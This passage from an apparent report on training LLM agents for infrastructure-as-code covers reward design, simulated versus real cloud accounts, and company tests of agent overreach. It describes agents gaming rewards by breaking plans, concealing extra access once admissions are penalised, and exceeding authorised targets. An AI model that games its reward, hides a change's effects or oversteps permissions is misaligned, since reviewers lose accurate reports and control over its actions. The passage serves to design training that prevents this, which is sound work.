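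The pipeline should supply realistic values and run the plan again. If there is still no plan, the edit should get no reward for success and be labeled "unknown", because treating a failed plan as clean would teach an agent to avoid the penalty by breaking the plan. Recording where each attempt stopped also helps. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) does this by separating validation, planning and policy failures. A clean scan alone should not count as success either, because Alsaid and colleagues found that most repairs that cleared their targeted warning never produced a plan.

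The benchmark covers only storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks, with databases and IAM planned for future work. Every task starts from an empty system, so no plan could have shown a deletion. A training set for safe edits would need existing databases, roles with several policies, shared buckets and some drift.

### Simulated clouds and real test accounts

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and each of Tu and Tu's training runs used 12,000. Waiting ten minutes for a real database on every attempt would take 2,000 hours in total, though a developer could run many attempts at once. A simulated cloud is much faster. *IaC Generation with LLMs* replaced AWS entirely with LocalStack, a program that imitates most AWS services on an ordinary computer.

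A simulation can accept configurations that the real cloud would reject. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform file that names an outdated machine image. The file passes the static checks but fails when AWS tries to create the server. Permissions may be a bigger problem for this kind of training. If the simulator doesn't enforce IAM, the reporting job will work even without the decryption permission, and the agent will learn to leave that permission out. The agent will learn to request more permissions than the job needs if the simulator refuses requests that AWS would allow.

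| | Simulated cloud | Real test account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and cost | Fast and cheap | Slow, and AWS charges for resources |
| Whether a permission works | Depends on the simulator | AWS's own decision |
| Resetting after an attempt | Restart the program | Delete everything, including what the agent created unexpectedly |
| If the agent leaves the task | Damage stays on one machine | It could reach anything its credentials allow |

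A sensible approach is to train mostly in simulation and repeat a sample of the attempts in real accounts. These accounts should have a spending limit, automatic clean-up and no access to production. When the simulated and real results differ, the developer can correct the simulator or drop the task. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) similarly combines validation, policy rules, price estimates and trial deployments in realistic sandboxes.

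### What AI companies have reported

GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of whether models exceed the authorised target, which suggests that developers can reduce overreach a great deal between models. The results don't identify which part of the training was responsible. Anthropic's auto mode figures don't either, because they measure the second model that blocks actions, not the agent itself.

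An agent can also lose its restraint on unfamiliar tasks, as Tu and Tu's model did. Developers who train an agent on infrastructure labels should therefore test every new version, including on tasks unlike those used in training.

### Penalising the effect instead of the admission

Suppose an agent grants the reporting job access to every bucket and writes in the pull request, "This also lets the job delete files." That sentence helps the reviewer. A training program could easily search for it and penalise it, but the agent could then avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out. Penalising the agent's written reasoning could likewise teach it to stop mentioning the extra access there while still granting it.

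The program that calculates the penalty should therefore use the plan, the policy comparison and the live resources, and ignore the agent's reasoning and its description of the change. The broad edit then receives the same penalty whether or not the agent discloses it. A developer could also give a small credit when the description matches the measured effects. The credit would have to be much smaller than the penalty, or an agent could increase its reward by making unnecessary changes and reporting them.
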